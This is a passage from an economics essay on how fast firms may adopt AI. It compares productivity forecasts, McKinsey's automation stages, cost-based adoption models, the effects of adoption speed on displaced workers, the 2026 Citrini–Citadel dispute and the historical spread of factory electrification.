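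Slow diffusion cuts the extreme scenario's gain by about two thirds, but the remaining gain is still about six times the modest scenario's 0.7 percent. AI that affects half of all tasks and more than doubles output per hour would raise productivity substantially even if firms used it for only a fifth of the work it could do. In the modest scenario, tripling diffusion to 60 percent raises the TFP gain only to about 2 percent.

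To compare these scenarios with ten-year forecasts, the MIT Stone Center converts them into yearly TFP growth of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points over six years. Acemoglu's figure is 0.07, and Arnon's averages about 0.15 through 2035. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) reviews a range of studies and arrives at 0.3 to 0.7 for the United States, which includes Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. Korinek and colleagues place Arnon's Penn Wharton forecast among those comparable to their substantial scenario. That seems wrong, because Arnon has GDP only 1.5 percent higher in 2035, about what the modest scenario reaches in 2030.

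### How much of the disagreement is about speed

Measured in logarithms, diffusion accounts for 37 percent of the gap between the modest and extreme scenarios, close to its share of the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's. Speed accounts for a little more than half of the gap between the OECD's slow and fast scenarios for the United States. By this measure, most of the disagreement is usually about how many tasks AI can affect and how much it helps with each.

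But these percentages depend on which two forecasts one compares. Between the mid-2026 starting point and the extreme scenario, capability and diffusion contribute about equally. The starting values are 14 percent of tasks affected, 10 percent of that work done with AI and a log productivity gain of 0.45, which give a TFP gain of about 0.4 percent under the shortcut formula. If capability rises to the extreme values while diffusion stays at 10 percent, the TFP gain reaches 2.4 percent by 2030. If diffusion rises to 60 percent while capability stays at its starting values, the gain is 2.3 percent. If both rise, it is 14.4 percent.

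Most of the extreme gain therefore comes from the share of tasks affected and the share of work done with AI rising together, and no calculation can assign that part to one of them. Readers also can't tell from a result alone which of the two a forecaster has in mind. The formula uses only the product of the two shares, so 30 percent times 40 percent has the same effect on productivity as 20 percent times 60 percent.

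Asking people about each input separately avoids this problem. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much of that people will use it for, and how much time it will save. The median answer for use was 40 percent, the same as in the substantial scenario, and the middle half of answers ran from 22 to 61 percent. Answers on capability, converted into a share of tasks affected, had a similar spread, from 20 to 59 percent.

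Respondents disagreed far more about how much AI helps than about its use. The middle half of answers implied from 9 to 177 percent more output per hour. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half. The wider disagreement about benefits is not surprising, because members of the public can see adoption around them, but few have measured AI's effect on a day's work.

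Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy and 401 members of the public. Participants gave probabilities for different levels of AI progress by 2030. They then made economic forecasts twice, once based on the progress they each expected and once assuming rapid progress.

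In the moderate scenario, AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days and runs research laboratories with some supervision. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial work. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent, for a total of 61 percent. On this question, they were about as confident in AI's abilities as AI experts, who gave the two scenarios a combined 62 percent. The accurate forecasters gave them 55 percent.

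Even so, the economists' median forecast was growth of 2.5 percent a year, somewhat above most official and private forecasts, which are closer to 2 percent. The median rose to 3.5 percent when they assumed rapid AI progress. The extra point would make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050, but 3.5 percent is far below the 15.4 percent growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. The AI in the rapid scenario seems at least as capable as the AI in the extreme one, since the extreme one leaves out advances in robotics. Different views of what AI will be able to do therefore can't fully explain the gap in growth.

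In their written reasons, the economists gave slow diffusion as one explanation. Some recalled that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they were in wide use. They also named limits that have little to do with firms' willingness to adopt AI, such as the time it takes to build power plants and data centres, an ageing population, and trade conflict. The institute varied AI's capability between its questions but left each respondent to judge the speed of adoption, so the 3.5 percent reflects all of these reasons together.

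The economists were also very unsure. In the rapid scenario, their 80 percent ranges for annual growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent. These ranges reflect each forecaster's own uncertainty, not disagreement among them. Part of that uncertainty may be about AI's abilities, because the scenario specifies them only for 2030 and leaves the next twenty years of progress open.

The dispute may instead be mainly about capability. The fifth of respondents who forecast the fastest growth by 2030 tended to argue that AI would produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh every other obstacle, not that firms would adopt it faster. A forecast that multiplies today's tasks by an adoption rate leaves out such breakthroughs. Evidence of slow adoption in offices would do little to change these respondents' minds, though breakthroughs also have to pass through factories, hospitals and regulators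 before they raise output.

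## Forecasts that date adoption from costs

Most productivity forecasts take their adoption rate from the history of older technologies or from the forecaster's judgement about 2030. A smaller group of models estimates the timing from costs. A firm has a reason to replace an hour of work once a machine can do it for less, so a forecaster can use the rate at which machines improve and get cheaper to estimate when they will become the cheaper option. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, has published such forecasts since 2017.

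### McKinsey's four stages

The institute breaks about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities and estimates the skills each one needs. Every activity then passes through four stages:

1. Technology reaches the level of skill the activity requires. Experts estimate the date.
2. Developers turn that ability into a product that works inside a firm.
3. The product becomes cheaper than the wages it would replace, which happens at different dates in different countries and occupations.
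4. Adoption follows an S-curve that takes 8 to 27 years to go from the first adopters to its plateau.

Suppose that by 2026 a camera system can judge flour as well as a baker, and that a vendor needs two years to turn it into a product. In 2028 the system costs a five-baker shop $28,800 a year, twice the $14,400 in wages it would save, and the price falls by a fifth every year. The price drops to the level of the wages saved in about three years, so American bakeries start buying in 2031. In a country where bakers earn half as much, the price has to halve again, and adoption starts in 2034. Half of the American bakeries that will ever buy the system have it by about 2035 on the fastest S-curve and by about 2045 on the slowest.

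In this example, costs determine when adoption starts, but the ten-year gap at the end comes entirely from the S-curve, which McKinsey takes from past technologies. If the curve runs from 1 to 99 percent of the ceiling, 8 and 27 years correspond to κ values of 1.15 and 0.34, and to 10-to-90 times of about 4 and 13 years. If the plateau is instead 90 percent of the ceiling, the 10-to-90 times are about 5 and 17 years.

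The third and fourth stages may count some of the same delay twice. Past technologies spread slowly partly because they were too expensive for most users at first, so their S-curves already include years of waiting for lower prices. But 27 years may be too short for some technologies, since the institute's own figure for the spread of electricity is more than 30 years.

### How the date for half of all work moved

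In 2017 the model projected that firms would automate half of current work time sometime between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint of 2053. *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) moved the range to 2030 to 2060 and the midpoint to 2045.

The change came mainly from the first stage. After generative AI appeared, experts expected machines to match human skills sooner. The institute moved the earliest year in which technology might understand language as well as a typical person from 2027 to 2023. The S-curve barely changed, with its upper limit going from 28 years to 27. The headline date therefore moved by eight years without any new evidence that firms were adopting technology faster.

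The earliest date comes from setting every input to its fastest value: the most optimistic expert estimates, the shortest development time, the quickest fall in costs and the eight-year S-curve. The latest date comes from setting them all to their slowest. McKinsey attaches no probability to either date. The midpoint matches the average of the two and is not a median forecast, which would have an even chance of being too early or too late.

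If the four stages were independent, four extremes together would be much less likely than any one of them, and a slow stage would often offset a fast one. If each stage also contributed equally to the 30-year range, a range for the total at the same confidence level as each stage's own would be half as wide, from the late 2030s to the early 2050s, because the squares of independent uncertainties add. But the stages are probably not independent. AI that writes good software also shortens development and lowers costs, so fast values may well occur together.

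The ends of the range can also be wrong. The earliest date in the 2023 version is five years before the one in the 2017 version, so the 2017 date was only the earliest consistent with its experts' estimates.

### The scenarios for 2030

*Agents, robots, and us*, published by the McKinsey Global Institute in November 2025, estimates that technology already demonstrated, including in laboratories, could in theory automate 57 percent of US work hours. Software, which the institute calls "agents", could do 44 percent and robots 13 percent. The 57 percent figure, McKinsey's most quoted recent number, measures exposure and does not forecast adoption. It is a cautious estimate because it comes from the late scenario of the institute's expert estimates, while the early scenario puts the share at 60 to 70 percent of hours worldwide.

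The adoption figure is 27 percent of current US work hours automated by 2030, slightly less than half of the technical potential. It is again the midpoint between an early and a late scenario. Adoption ranges from 20 percent in healthcare to 31 percent in manufacturing.

The latest scenarios, for ten European countries, are in the May 2026 European edition of *Agents, robots, and us*. Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues (2026) put the technical potential at 58 percent of hours. In their midpoint scenario, firms automate 25 percent of hours by 2030. In a slower scenario, between the midpoint and late ones, they automate 15 percent. If both figures are simple averages, firms automate about 5 percent of hours by 2030 in the late scenario and about 45 percent in the early one, a ninefold difference less than four years ahead. Two years earlier, McKinsey's *A new future of work* gave up to 30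 percent for 2030 in its midpoint scenario. The studies cover different countries, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that McKinsey has become less optimistic.

Firms do 12 percent of all work with AI by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario and 30 percent in their extreme one. McKinsey's midpoint for the United States, 27 percent of hours, is close to the extreme scenario. But it also counts robots and older kinds of software, and leaving out robots, which account for 23 percent of the value, lowers it to roughly 21 percent. Automating an hour is also a stronger claim than using AI during it, since a worker may use AI for a task and still spend most of the original time on it.

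Johansson and colleagues estimate the value of automation by multiplying each occupation's automated hours by its wages. For the ten countries, this gives $1.9 trillion in the midpoint scenario and $1.1 trillion in the slower one. The slower figure is 58 percent of the midpoint figure, close to the 60 percent ratio between the scenarios' shares of automated hours (15 and 25 percent), so the $800 billion gap comes from the assumed speed. Both figures leave out the cost of buying and running the machines. In the model, a firm starts to adopt when a machine costs as much as the wages it replaces, so the firm saves nothing at that point, but Johansson and colleagues count the full wage as value.

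### Minimum viable scale

Svanberg and colleagues examined the third stage, the comparison between machine costs and wages, in much more detail for computer vision. They searched a US government database of nearly 20,000 work tasks and found 420 that a vision system could do. They then asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker must be to keep the job, and estimated the cost of a system that accurate, partly from 35 case studies.

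Their formula adds up the cost of a system over a five-year life:

Cost = E + D + T + Σ [ (M + K·D′) / 1.05ᵗ + (R + K·T′) / (1.05 × 1.22)ᵗ ], for t = 0 to 4

E, D and T are the initial costs of engineering, data and training. M is yearly maintenance and R is the yearly cost of running the system. The system needs retraining K times a year because conditions change, for example when a bakery switches to a new kind of flour. Each round of retraining costs D′ in data and T′ in computing. Dividing by 1.05 for each year accounts for a 5 percent interest rate, and the extra 1.22 accounts for the falling price of computing. Over five years, $1,000 a year of maintenance adds about $4,500 to the cost, and $1,000 a year of computing adds about $3,200.

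High accuracy can be very expensive. In the relationship they use, the number of training examples needed is proportional to the error rate raised to the power of −1/0.12, or about −8.3. Halving the error rate, for instance from 10 to 5 percent, therefore takes about 320 times as many examples.

A system is worth buying only if the firm uses it on enough work to cover these costs. The minimum viable scale is the amount of work at which the average cost of using the system equals the cost of human labour. The small bakery's savings of $14,400 a year over five years are worth about $65,000 today at the same interest rate.

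Suppose developing and maintaining the flour checker costs $500,000 over its life, and equipping and running it at each bakery costs another $15,000. Each five-baker shop then contributes about $50,000 towards development, so the system breaks even at a minimum viable scale of fifty bakers, either across ten such shops or in one plant.

Svanberg and colleagues made this comparison for each task and firm size in the US non-farm economy and arrived at the 23 percent that Acemoglu and Arnon use. Most of the remaining vision work is spread across firms too small to justify their own systems.

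### Cheaper systems and shared systems

If all the costs of a system fall by 22 percent a year, the minimum viable scale halves roughly every 2.8 years. A plant with fifty bakers can then justify the flour checker about nine years after a company with five hundred bakers, and a shop with five bakers about nine years after that. The hundredfold difference in size spreads adoption over 18.5 years. This probit mechanism produces a diffusion time within McKinsey's range of 8 to 27 years without relying on historical diffusion times. If costs instead halved every year, the same firms would adopt within seven years of one another.

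Total costs are unlikely to fall that steadily, because the formula makes only computing cheaper over time. Engineers' pay and the cost of collecting pictures of bad flour stay the same. Cheaper computing may therefore have a limited effect. In Aghion and Bunel's forecast, computing costs fall to about a twelfth of their starting level in ten years, but the share of exposed work worth automating only about doubles.

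In March 2026, Li and colleagues used a similar cost model and found that sharing a system among firms can make a much larger difference. They took accuracy requirements from a survey of 3,778 people who know the tasks, and ran experiments to measure how a vision system's performance improves with more data, more training and a larger model. In their model, a firm buys nothing if development alone costs more than the wages the system could save. Otherwise, the firm pays for more accuracy until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it would save, so people often still do part of the task.

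For the flour checker, this choice depends on how many bakeries share the system. Suppose a system that handles 80 percent of the checks costs $20,000 a year to develop and maintain, one that handles 95 percent costs $60,000, and one that handles 99.9 percent costs $1 million. The table divides these costs equally among the bakeries and ignores the cost of equipping each site.

| Five-baker shops sharing the system | Yearly gain per shop at 80% of checks | At 95% | At 99.9% | Best choice |
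|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$8,480 | −$46,320 | −$985,614 | No system |
| 10 | $9,520 | $7,680 | −$85,614 | 80% |
| 100 | $11,320 | $13,080 | $4,386 | 95% |
| 10,000 | $11,518 | $13,674 | $14,286 | 99.9% |

Sharing a system among firms makes it affordable and makes it worthwhile to automate more of the task. Li and colleagues report the same pattern. When each firm builds its own system, partial automation accounts for most of the 11 percent worth automating. When one service supplies every firm that does the task, firms that adopt it typically leave only a small part of the task to people.

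Shared services also weaken the link between firm size and adoption date. A five-baker shop pays only its share of development costs from the start, so it no longer has to wait 18 years for them to fall. Small and large bakeries could begin at about the same time, and the S-curve would be much steeper than one based on firm sizes. The adoption date would then depend largely on when a vendor decides the market is worth serving, which neither cost model predicts.

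### What the cost models leave out

Both vision studies start from today's list of tasks. Svanberg and colleagues assume that the first systems don't change how firms divide up work. They acknowledge that adjustments like those that followed electricity could matter much more over a longer period. For example, a bakery might have the mill check the flour before delivery, so that its bakers no longer need to.

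Reorganization can make adoption slower as well as more valuable. Johansson and colleagues report that nearly 90 percent of companies say they use AI regularly, but fewer than 40 percent see measurable results. They suggest this may be because companies add AI to single tasks inside processes designed without it. A cost model that omits the expense of redesigning those processes will predict adoption too early, and one that omits the benefits will underestimate the value of adoption, because those benefits can exceed the wages of the people who used to do the task.

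Automation can become profitable before regulation allows it. If food inspectors required a person to sign off every sack of flour, a cheaper camera would save the bakery little until the rule changed. McKinsey lists labour laws and customer acceptance among the factors affecting adoption, but a general range of S-curves cannot show which occupations they will delay. According to McKinsey Global Institute, roughly 10 percent of US occupations require at least one skill by law, mostly in fields such as healthcare, law and public services. Forecast dates for the whole economy may therefore be off by less than those for nurses or lawyers.

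The models also cover only existing firms' decisions about replacing their own workers, and leave out new firms built around the technology. A new bakery can design its production line around the cameras, with no old process to dismantle and no staff to retrain. It may sell bread more cheaply and take customers from older shops. The share of flour that cameras check would then rise even if no older shop bought one.

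Svanberg and colleagues' calculation holds the sizes of US firms fixed, so it leaves out a similar effect that occurs when large firms grow at the expense of small ones. If the five-baker shops lost half of their business to plants with fifty bakers, the share of checks worth automating would rise even if the system's price didn't fall. These estimates are therefore probably too low over ten or twenty years, because they leave out entry and competition. The omission matters less over two or three years, because new firms need time to win customers.

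### From vision systems to general models

The 23 and 11 percent figures apply to systems that a firm pays to adapt to one visual task. The developer of a general language model, by contrast, has already paid for training and sells access to millions of users, so for a firm the model is close to the shared system in the last row of the table.

For simple uses, the minimum viable scale is then very small. Suppose the bakery pays $20 a month for an AI service that drafts emails to suppliers. A baker's time costs about $23 an hour at $48,000 a year, so the subscription pays for itself if it saves a little over ten hours a year. For such uses, the main obstacle in the vision studies, development costs spread over too little work, has almost disappeared.

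Much of it returns when the firm wants the model to do a whole task. If the bakery paid $10,000 to connect the service to its stock records and its suppliers' ordering systems, and the connection lasted five years, it would cost $2,000 a year plus the subscription. To break even, the service would have to save nearly a hundred hours a year, or almost two hours a week, and more if someone had to check the orders. A plant with fifty bakers might easily save that much time, but a small shop might not. Adoption again depends on the firm's size, although the threshold is much lower than for the flour checker.

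The link between accuracy and cost also carries over to some extent. Li and colleagues argue that language models have similar cost curves, in which good performance is relatively cheap and near-perfect performance can cost orders of magnitude more. They expect their framework to extend beyond vision, and they expect the share of work worth automating to be considerably larger once language models are included, since these cover more kinds of task. The relationship between cost, scale and accuracy therefore seems a reasonable guide to AI bought as a service, but the vision percentages do not.

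The vision figures fit physical work better. McKinsey's breakdown treats robots and software agents separately, since robots usually need more upfront investment and take longer to install, while software agents can spread faster. A bakery that wants a machine to check its flour still needs a camera above the sacks, and each site has to pay much of that cost even if many firms share the software.

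## What adoption speed does to workers

In a simple logistic forecast, adoption speed doesn't change how much work firms eventually automate, but it does change how many people lose their jobs in the same year. Suppose each job's worth of automated work displaces one worker. The number displaced each year is then the slope of the adoption curve multiplied by its ceiling:

displacement flow = share of work automated × κ × a × (1 − a)

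The flow peaks at the halfway mark, where the curve is steepest:

peak displacement flow = share of work automated × κ/4

Halving the 10-to-90 time therefore doubles the peak.

Suppose firms in a town of 100,000 workers will eventually automate 35 percent of all work and have already automated a tenth of that. They will displace another 31,500 people no matter how fast they adopt AI. If the adoption speed κ is 0.30, job losses peak after about seven years at 2,625 a year. If κ is 1, they peak after about two years at 8,750 a year.

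It is a strong assumption that each job's worth of automated work displaces one worker. For example, a shop with five bakers that buys a flour checker saves about 30% of one baker's time. That is too little to eliminate a job, so the shop may bake more bread or shorten shifts instead. The assumption fits better where AI takes over most of a person's work.

### A queue for retraining

Levy Yeyati starts from the same 35 percent and the same two speeds, and adds a retraining system with limited room. Displaced workers need courses, credentials, counselling or a move to another city before they can start a new job, and governments and firms can't expand these overnight. The number of people who complete the process each year is

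completions = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z))

U is the number of people still in the process, and Z is the system's capacity, the most people who can complete the process in a year. The 1.26 comes from US federal training records and means that people take about nine and a half months on average when there is no queue.

Levy Yeyati sets the reference capacity at 2.625 percent of the workforce a year, or 2,625 people in the town, which equals the peak flow on the slower path. With 1,000 people in the process, about 1,000 finish each year, so the average wait is one year. With 10,000, only about 2,600 finish each year, so the average wait is almost four years.

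As adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, the town's firms displace 28,000 people. On the slow path this takes 14.6 years, enough time for the system to handle 38,000 people. On the fast path it takes 4.4 years, and the system could handle only 11,500, so at least 16,000 people would still be waiting or would have given up when adoption reached 90 percent.

In the model, displaced workers occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force for good, for example through disability insurance or early retirement, and they take it if it is worth more than staying in the queue. Staying is worth less when the queue is longer. It is also worth less when many displaced workers move into new jobs at once, because their arrival lowers pay in those jobs.

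On the slow path, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force persistently, compared with 26 percent on the fast one. In the town, that is about 2,500 people compared with 8,200.

Faster adoption also benefits the economy by bringing the productivity gain sooner. On average, each part of the gain arrives about 8.5 years after the start on the slow path and 2.6 years after the start on the fast one. The larger the gain, the more its earlier arrival is worth. Levy Yeyati estimates that the fast path breaks even in welfare if full adoption raises labour productivity by a further 7.2 percent, after subtracting the cost of the machines. It breaks even in market output if the gain is 12.0 percent.

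Output lost when people leave the labour force accounts for 8.1 of the 12.0 points, and time spent in the queue accounts for 3.8. The welfare figure is lower because people value time outside work. In the model, that time is worth 58 percent of the earnings they give up, an estimate based on an experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of hours and pay.

Under the four-factor formula, reaching 7.2 percent would require the newly automated work to become about 38 percent cheaper if firms automate another 31.5 percent of labour tasks and labour earns 60 percent of income. Aghion and Bunel's assumed saving of 40 percent would just be enough, but Acemoglu's 27 percent would not. Breaking even in output would take a saving of more than 60 percent.

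### Which results depend on which assumptions

The 8 percent is an input that Levy Yeyati took from a January 2024 survey of displaced American workers, adjusting the model until the slow path reproduced it. Only the rise to 26 percent is a prediction, and it depends heavily on capacity, which nobody has measured. With half the reference capacity, exit rises from 24 to 45 percent of displaced workers.

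| Retraining capacity (% of workforce a year) | Gain needed to break even in welfare | Gain needed to break even in market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63 | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31 | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44 | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The required gain falls again in the last row because such a small system loses many workers even on the slow path, so faster adoption does less extra harm.

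It is hard to say which row is most realistic. The main US federal training programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, while the model's reference capacity, applied to the whole American workforce, would be about 4.5 million people a year. But capacity in the model covers every route back to work, and most people who lose a job find another without a government course. If completions rose in proportion to the number of people waiting, congestion would disappear, along with most of the harm from faster adoption.

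The share of work that firms eventually automate matters almost as much. The gain needed to break even in welfare falls to 3.8 percent if that share is 25 percent instead of 35, and rises to 9.9 percent if it is 45. Valuing time outside work at 30 percent of lost earnings raises the break-even gain to 9.5 percent. Letting capacity grow by 5 percent a year lowers it only to 6.5 percent, and using a different formula for the queue barely changes it.

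The workers' response is less certain than these tests suggest. Levy Yeyati estimates it from the effect of ten extra weeks of unemployment benefits, which slightly reduced the number of long-term unemployed people who stopped looking for work. The model assumes that a quarter of such withdrawals are lasting and applies the estimate to waits of several years, to which people might respond very differently.

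### Why firms may adopt too early

A firm that dismisses a worker when the queue of displaced workers is long also delays everyone else in it. Levy Yeyati estimates that at the peak of the slow path, each additional displaced worker costs the others 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. The firm doesn't pay this cost, so it has no reason to wait until the queue is shorter.

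Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, reached a similar conclusion using a model with no retraining queue. In their model, displaced workers earn less at first, recover slowly, and can't borrow enough against their later income, so a dollar today is worth much more to them than the market interest rate implies. Firms use that interest rate to decide when to automate, so they automate too early.

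If the government can't compensate these workers directly, the best policy in the model is a temporary tax on automation. It starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and disappears by about year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations 0.08 percent. Overall welfare rises by a modest 0.20 percent. But Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to US occupational wages since 1980, while adoption on the fast AI path goes from 10 percent of its ceiling to 50 percent in just over two years.

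In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) also support a temporary tax but find no benefit from slower technological progress. They studied the automation of routine jobs in the United States and estimated that only 2.7 percent of the affected workers moved to other kinds of work each year. At that rate, half of them would still be in the shrinking occupations after about 26 years. The affected workers' incomes fell by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000, which in the paper's model justifies a tax of 7.5 to 10 percent on automation technology in the first decade.

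A small tax mainly deters firms that gain little from automating, so the economy loses little output. Slowing progress makes the technology worse for every firm, including those that gain the most. A forecaster could draw the same adoption curve whether κ is lowered because of a tax or because models improve more slowly, but the effects on welfare would differ.

### Retirement, young workers and new jobs

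If workers retire or change occupation as fast as firms automate, firms can cut jobs by not replacing workers who leave. Under the logistic formula, departures would have to keep up with κ × a, the share of the work still to be automated that firms automate each year. On the slow path, that share is 3 percent at the start and 15 percent at the halfway mark.

With careers of about 40 years, roughly 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. Adding the 2.7 percent who moved out of routine jobs in Lehr and Restrepo's estimate brings turnover to about 5 percent a year. That keeps up with the slow path only until adoption reaches about 17 percent of its ceiling, and it is already too slow for the fast path at 10 percent. For turnover to keep up until adoption is halfway to its ceiling, adoption would have to take about 42 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of that ceiling. People change employers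 far more often than this, but a baker who moves to another bakery remains exposed to the same technology.

Shrinking a workforce without layoffs also hurts job seekers. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers, paid 70 percent of the human wage, compete with people for openings. The market began with 250 positions, and at the end twelve fewer people had jobs than in a simulation without AI. When the simulation ruled out dismissals, the gap was five, because AI still filled some openings.

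In the same simulation, much of the damage was temporary. Unemployment was 8.3 percentage points higher than without AI in the period when AI arrived and 9.1 points higher in the next. The gap narrowed to 2.9 points by the middle of the run, then widened to 4.5 by the end. Of the workers firms dismissed, 94 percent found another job at some point.

How quickly workers move into new occupations also depends on what those jobs require. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared American men's employment after two waves of innovation. After 1900, workers of all ages moved into the growing manufacturing occupations. After 1980, pay rose quickly in occupations that relied on computers and communications technology, but those occupations' share of employment grew only after 2000, and younger workers accounted for all of that growth. Adão and colleagues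 attribute much of the difference to skills, because the tasks in factory jobs were closer to what older workers already did.

AI could fit either pattern. A displaced accounts clerk can probably learn to check an AI system's invoices more easily than to become a nurse. If AI mainly creates jobs like nursing, school leavers will fill many of them, and new generations will take decades to replace the existing workforce.

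New tasks could also reduce displacement directly. If the bakery uses the time saved on flour checks to start a catering service, its bakers never enter the retraining queue. New jobs elsewhere help less in Levy Yeyati's model. Even when workers who move to other sectors lose much less pay, the gain needed to break even stays near 8 percent, because they still have to retrain first.

### The dispute over 2028

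In February 2026, two financial firms published sharply different accounts of what AI would do to jobs, and much of their disagreement was about speed. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as an investment memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the stock market has fallen 38 percent from its peak. In this scenario, companies dismiss office workers and spend part of the savings on better AI, which lets them dismiss more. The people who lose their jobs spend less, so other companies cut costs in the same way. The memo calls this a loop with "no natural brake".

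The preface calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction", and the firm's own outlook in June 2026 was "medium-term bullish on the US economy" (Citrini, 2026, *Macro Memo*). The scenario is still useful because readers can check its dated events, such as a recession by the second quarter of 2027 and 487,000 new unemployment claims in one week of the following quarter.

Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) replied that technologies spread along an S-curve, that the cost of computing limits how far AI can replace people, and that labour market data showed little sign of disruption.

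The displacement formula gives a rough estimate of how fast adoption would have to be in the scenario. Unemployment was 4.28 percent in early 2026, so it would have to rise by almost 6 points in 28 months. The table uses Levy Yeyati's reference assumptions and starts adoption at 10 percent of its ceiling in February 2026. It counts every displaced worker in the queue as unemployed and leaves out people who leave the labour force.

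| κ | 10-to-90 time (years) | Unemployment in mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14.6 | 5.5% |
| 0.73 | 6.0 | 10.2% |
| 1.00 | 4.4 | 15% |

Citrini Research's unemployment figure therefore requires a κ of about 0.73, almost the same as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which is fast but not absurd. If adoption instead started at 2 percent of its ceiling, κ would have to be about 1.3, and adoption would rise from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling in 3.5 years. Falling consumer spending and a credit crisis also raise unemployment in Citrini's scenario, so AI would not have to displace as many people as the table assumes.

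All three rows follow an S-curve, so the shape alone cannot show that adoption will be slow. An S-curve also speeds up at first. At 10 percent of the ceiling, the displacement flow is only 36 percent of its eventual peak, so both a slow and a fairly fast curve would produce a calm labour market early on. To show that adoption will be slow, Citadel Securities needs evidence about κ, and the history of earlier technologies helps only if AI spreads at a similar speed.

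Its survey evidence is more relevant. The share of American adults who use generative AI at work every day had been "unexpectedly stable". With a κ of 1, adoption would rise from 10 percent to 23 percent in one year, which a survey would probably detect, but with a κ of 0.30 it would reach only 13 percent. Stable use is therefore evidence against the fastest paths, at least up to early 2026. But the number of daily users is a poor measure of displacement, because a company whose AI agent handles all its invoices may need one supervisor in place of ten clerks.

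The argument about computing costs depends on how much cheaper AI is than people. If firms automate quickly, they bid up the price of computing, and they stop when AI costs as much as the workers it would replace. Citrini Research describes an AI agent that does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, a price that would have to rise 75-fold to match the manager's salary. In the same essay, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million while its AI spending rises from $5 million to $20 million. The extra $15 million of AI replaces $30 million of wages, so a doubling of the price would remove the saving. Citadel Securities gives no figure for the price at which firms would stop. A shortage of computing would also ease as companies built more data centres, so it seems more likely to lower κ than to lower the ceiling permanently.

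Citadel Securities also argues that output can't boom while demand collapses, since everything an economy produces counts as someone's spending or investment. This is correct, but it does not rule out the scenario, because real GDP in the scenario is falling by 2027. Higher spending also does not guarantee jobs for the people who lost theirs, since companies could spend their savings on data centres while former office workers remained unemployed.

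However, the loop slows as firms run out of work that AI can do, and profits that owners spend or invest support demand elsewhere. Some displaced workers in the essay also take lower-paid jobs, including a product manager who becomes a driver and earns $45,000. Their lower pay reduces spending, but their new jobs keep unemployment lower than it would otherwise be.

Citadel Securities lists conditions for a lasting collapse in demand, including near-total replacement of labour, almost no new investment to offset lost wages and no government response. A few years of high unemployment would require much less. In the table, unemployment passes 10 percent while firms are still automating less than 15 percent of all work.

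Slow adoption doesn't guarantee that workers share the gains. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, cites the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. A longer transition gives people more time to retrain, but their pay still depends on how much employers need their work.

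## Electricity and computers

Forecasters who base AI's adoption speed on history usually use electricity or computers, as Filippucci and colleagues did for their slow and medium paths. Both technologies spread for years before productivity growth rose. Economists still disagree about why, and the reason matters because only some causes of the delay could recur with AI.

### From steam engines to motors

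In the late nineteenth century, a typical American factory ran on one steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) uses engineers' reports from the period to describe how manufacturers replaced this system. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order.

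Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* lists the horsepower factories installed from each source, along with output per hour worked. The table converts these figures into shares and growth rates.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive power | Growth in output per hour over the following decade (% a year) |
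|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 1.4 |
| 1899 | 5% | 1.3 |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.1 |
| 1919 | 53% | 5.6 |
| 1929 | 78% | 2.0 (to 1937) |
| 1939 | 86% | |

If the ceiling was 100 percent, the rise from 5 to 78 percent in thirty years implies a κ of about 0.14 and a 10-to-90 time of about 31 years. But κ was about 0.19 between 1899 and 1909 and only 0.12 over the next twenty years, so no single value fits the whole period well. A forecaster in 1909 who extended the previous decade's speed would have predicted 68 percent for 1919 and 93 percent for 1929, both about 15 points too high.

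Horsepower is also an imperfect measure of how much work motors did. A motor that drives one machine must be strong enough for that machine's heaviest load, whereas a motor that drives a group needs only enough power for the group's average load, plus a margin. Giving each machine its own motor therefore often took five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving machines in groups. If a factory ran half of its machines from a 50-horsepower steam engine and the other half from individual motors totalling 300 horsepower, electricity would make up 86 percent of its horsepower but drive only half of its machines. This effect probably explains some of the rise in the 1920s, so motors may have taken over factory work more slowly than the table suggests.

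Output per hour grew at about the same pace for thirty years while electric motors went from supplying almost no factory power to supplying half of it, and then growth sped up sharply.

### Why the shafts stayed
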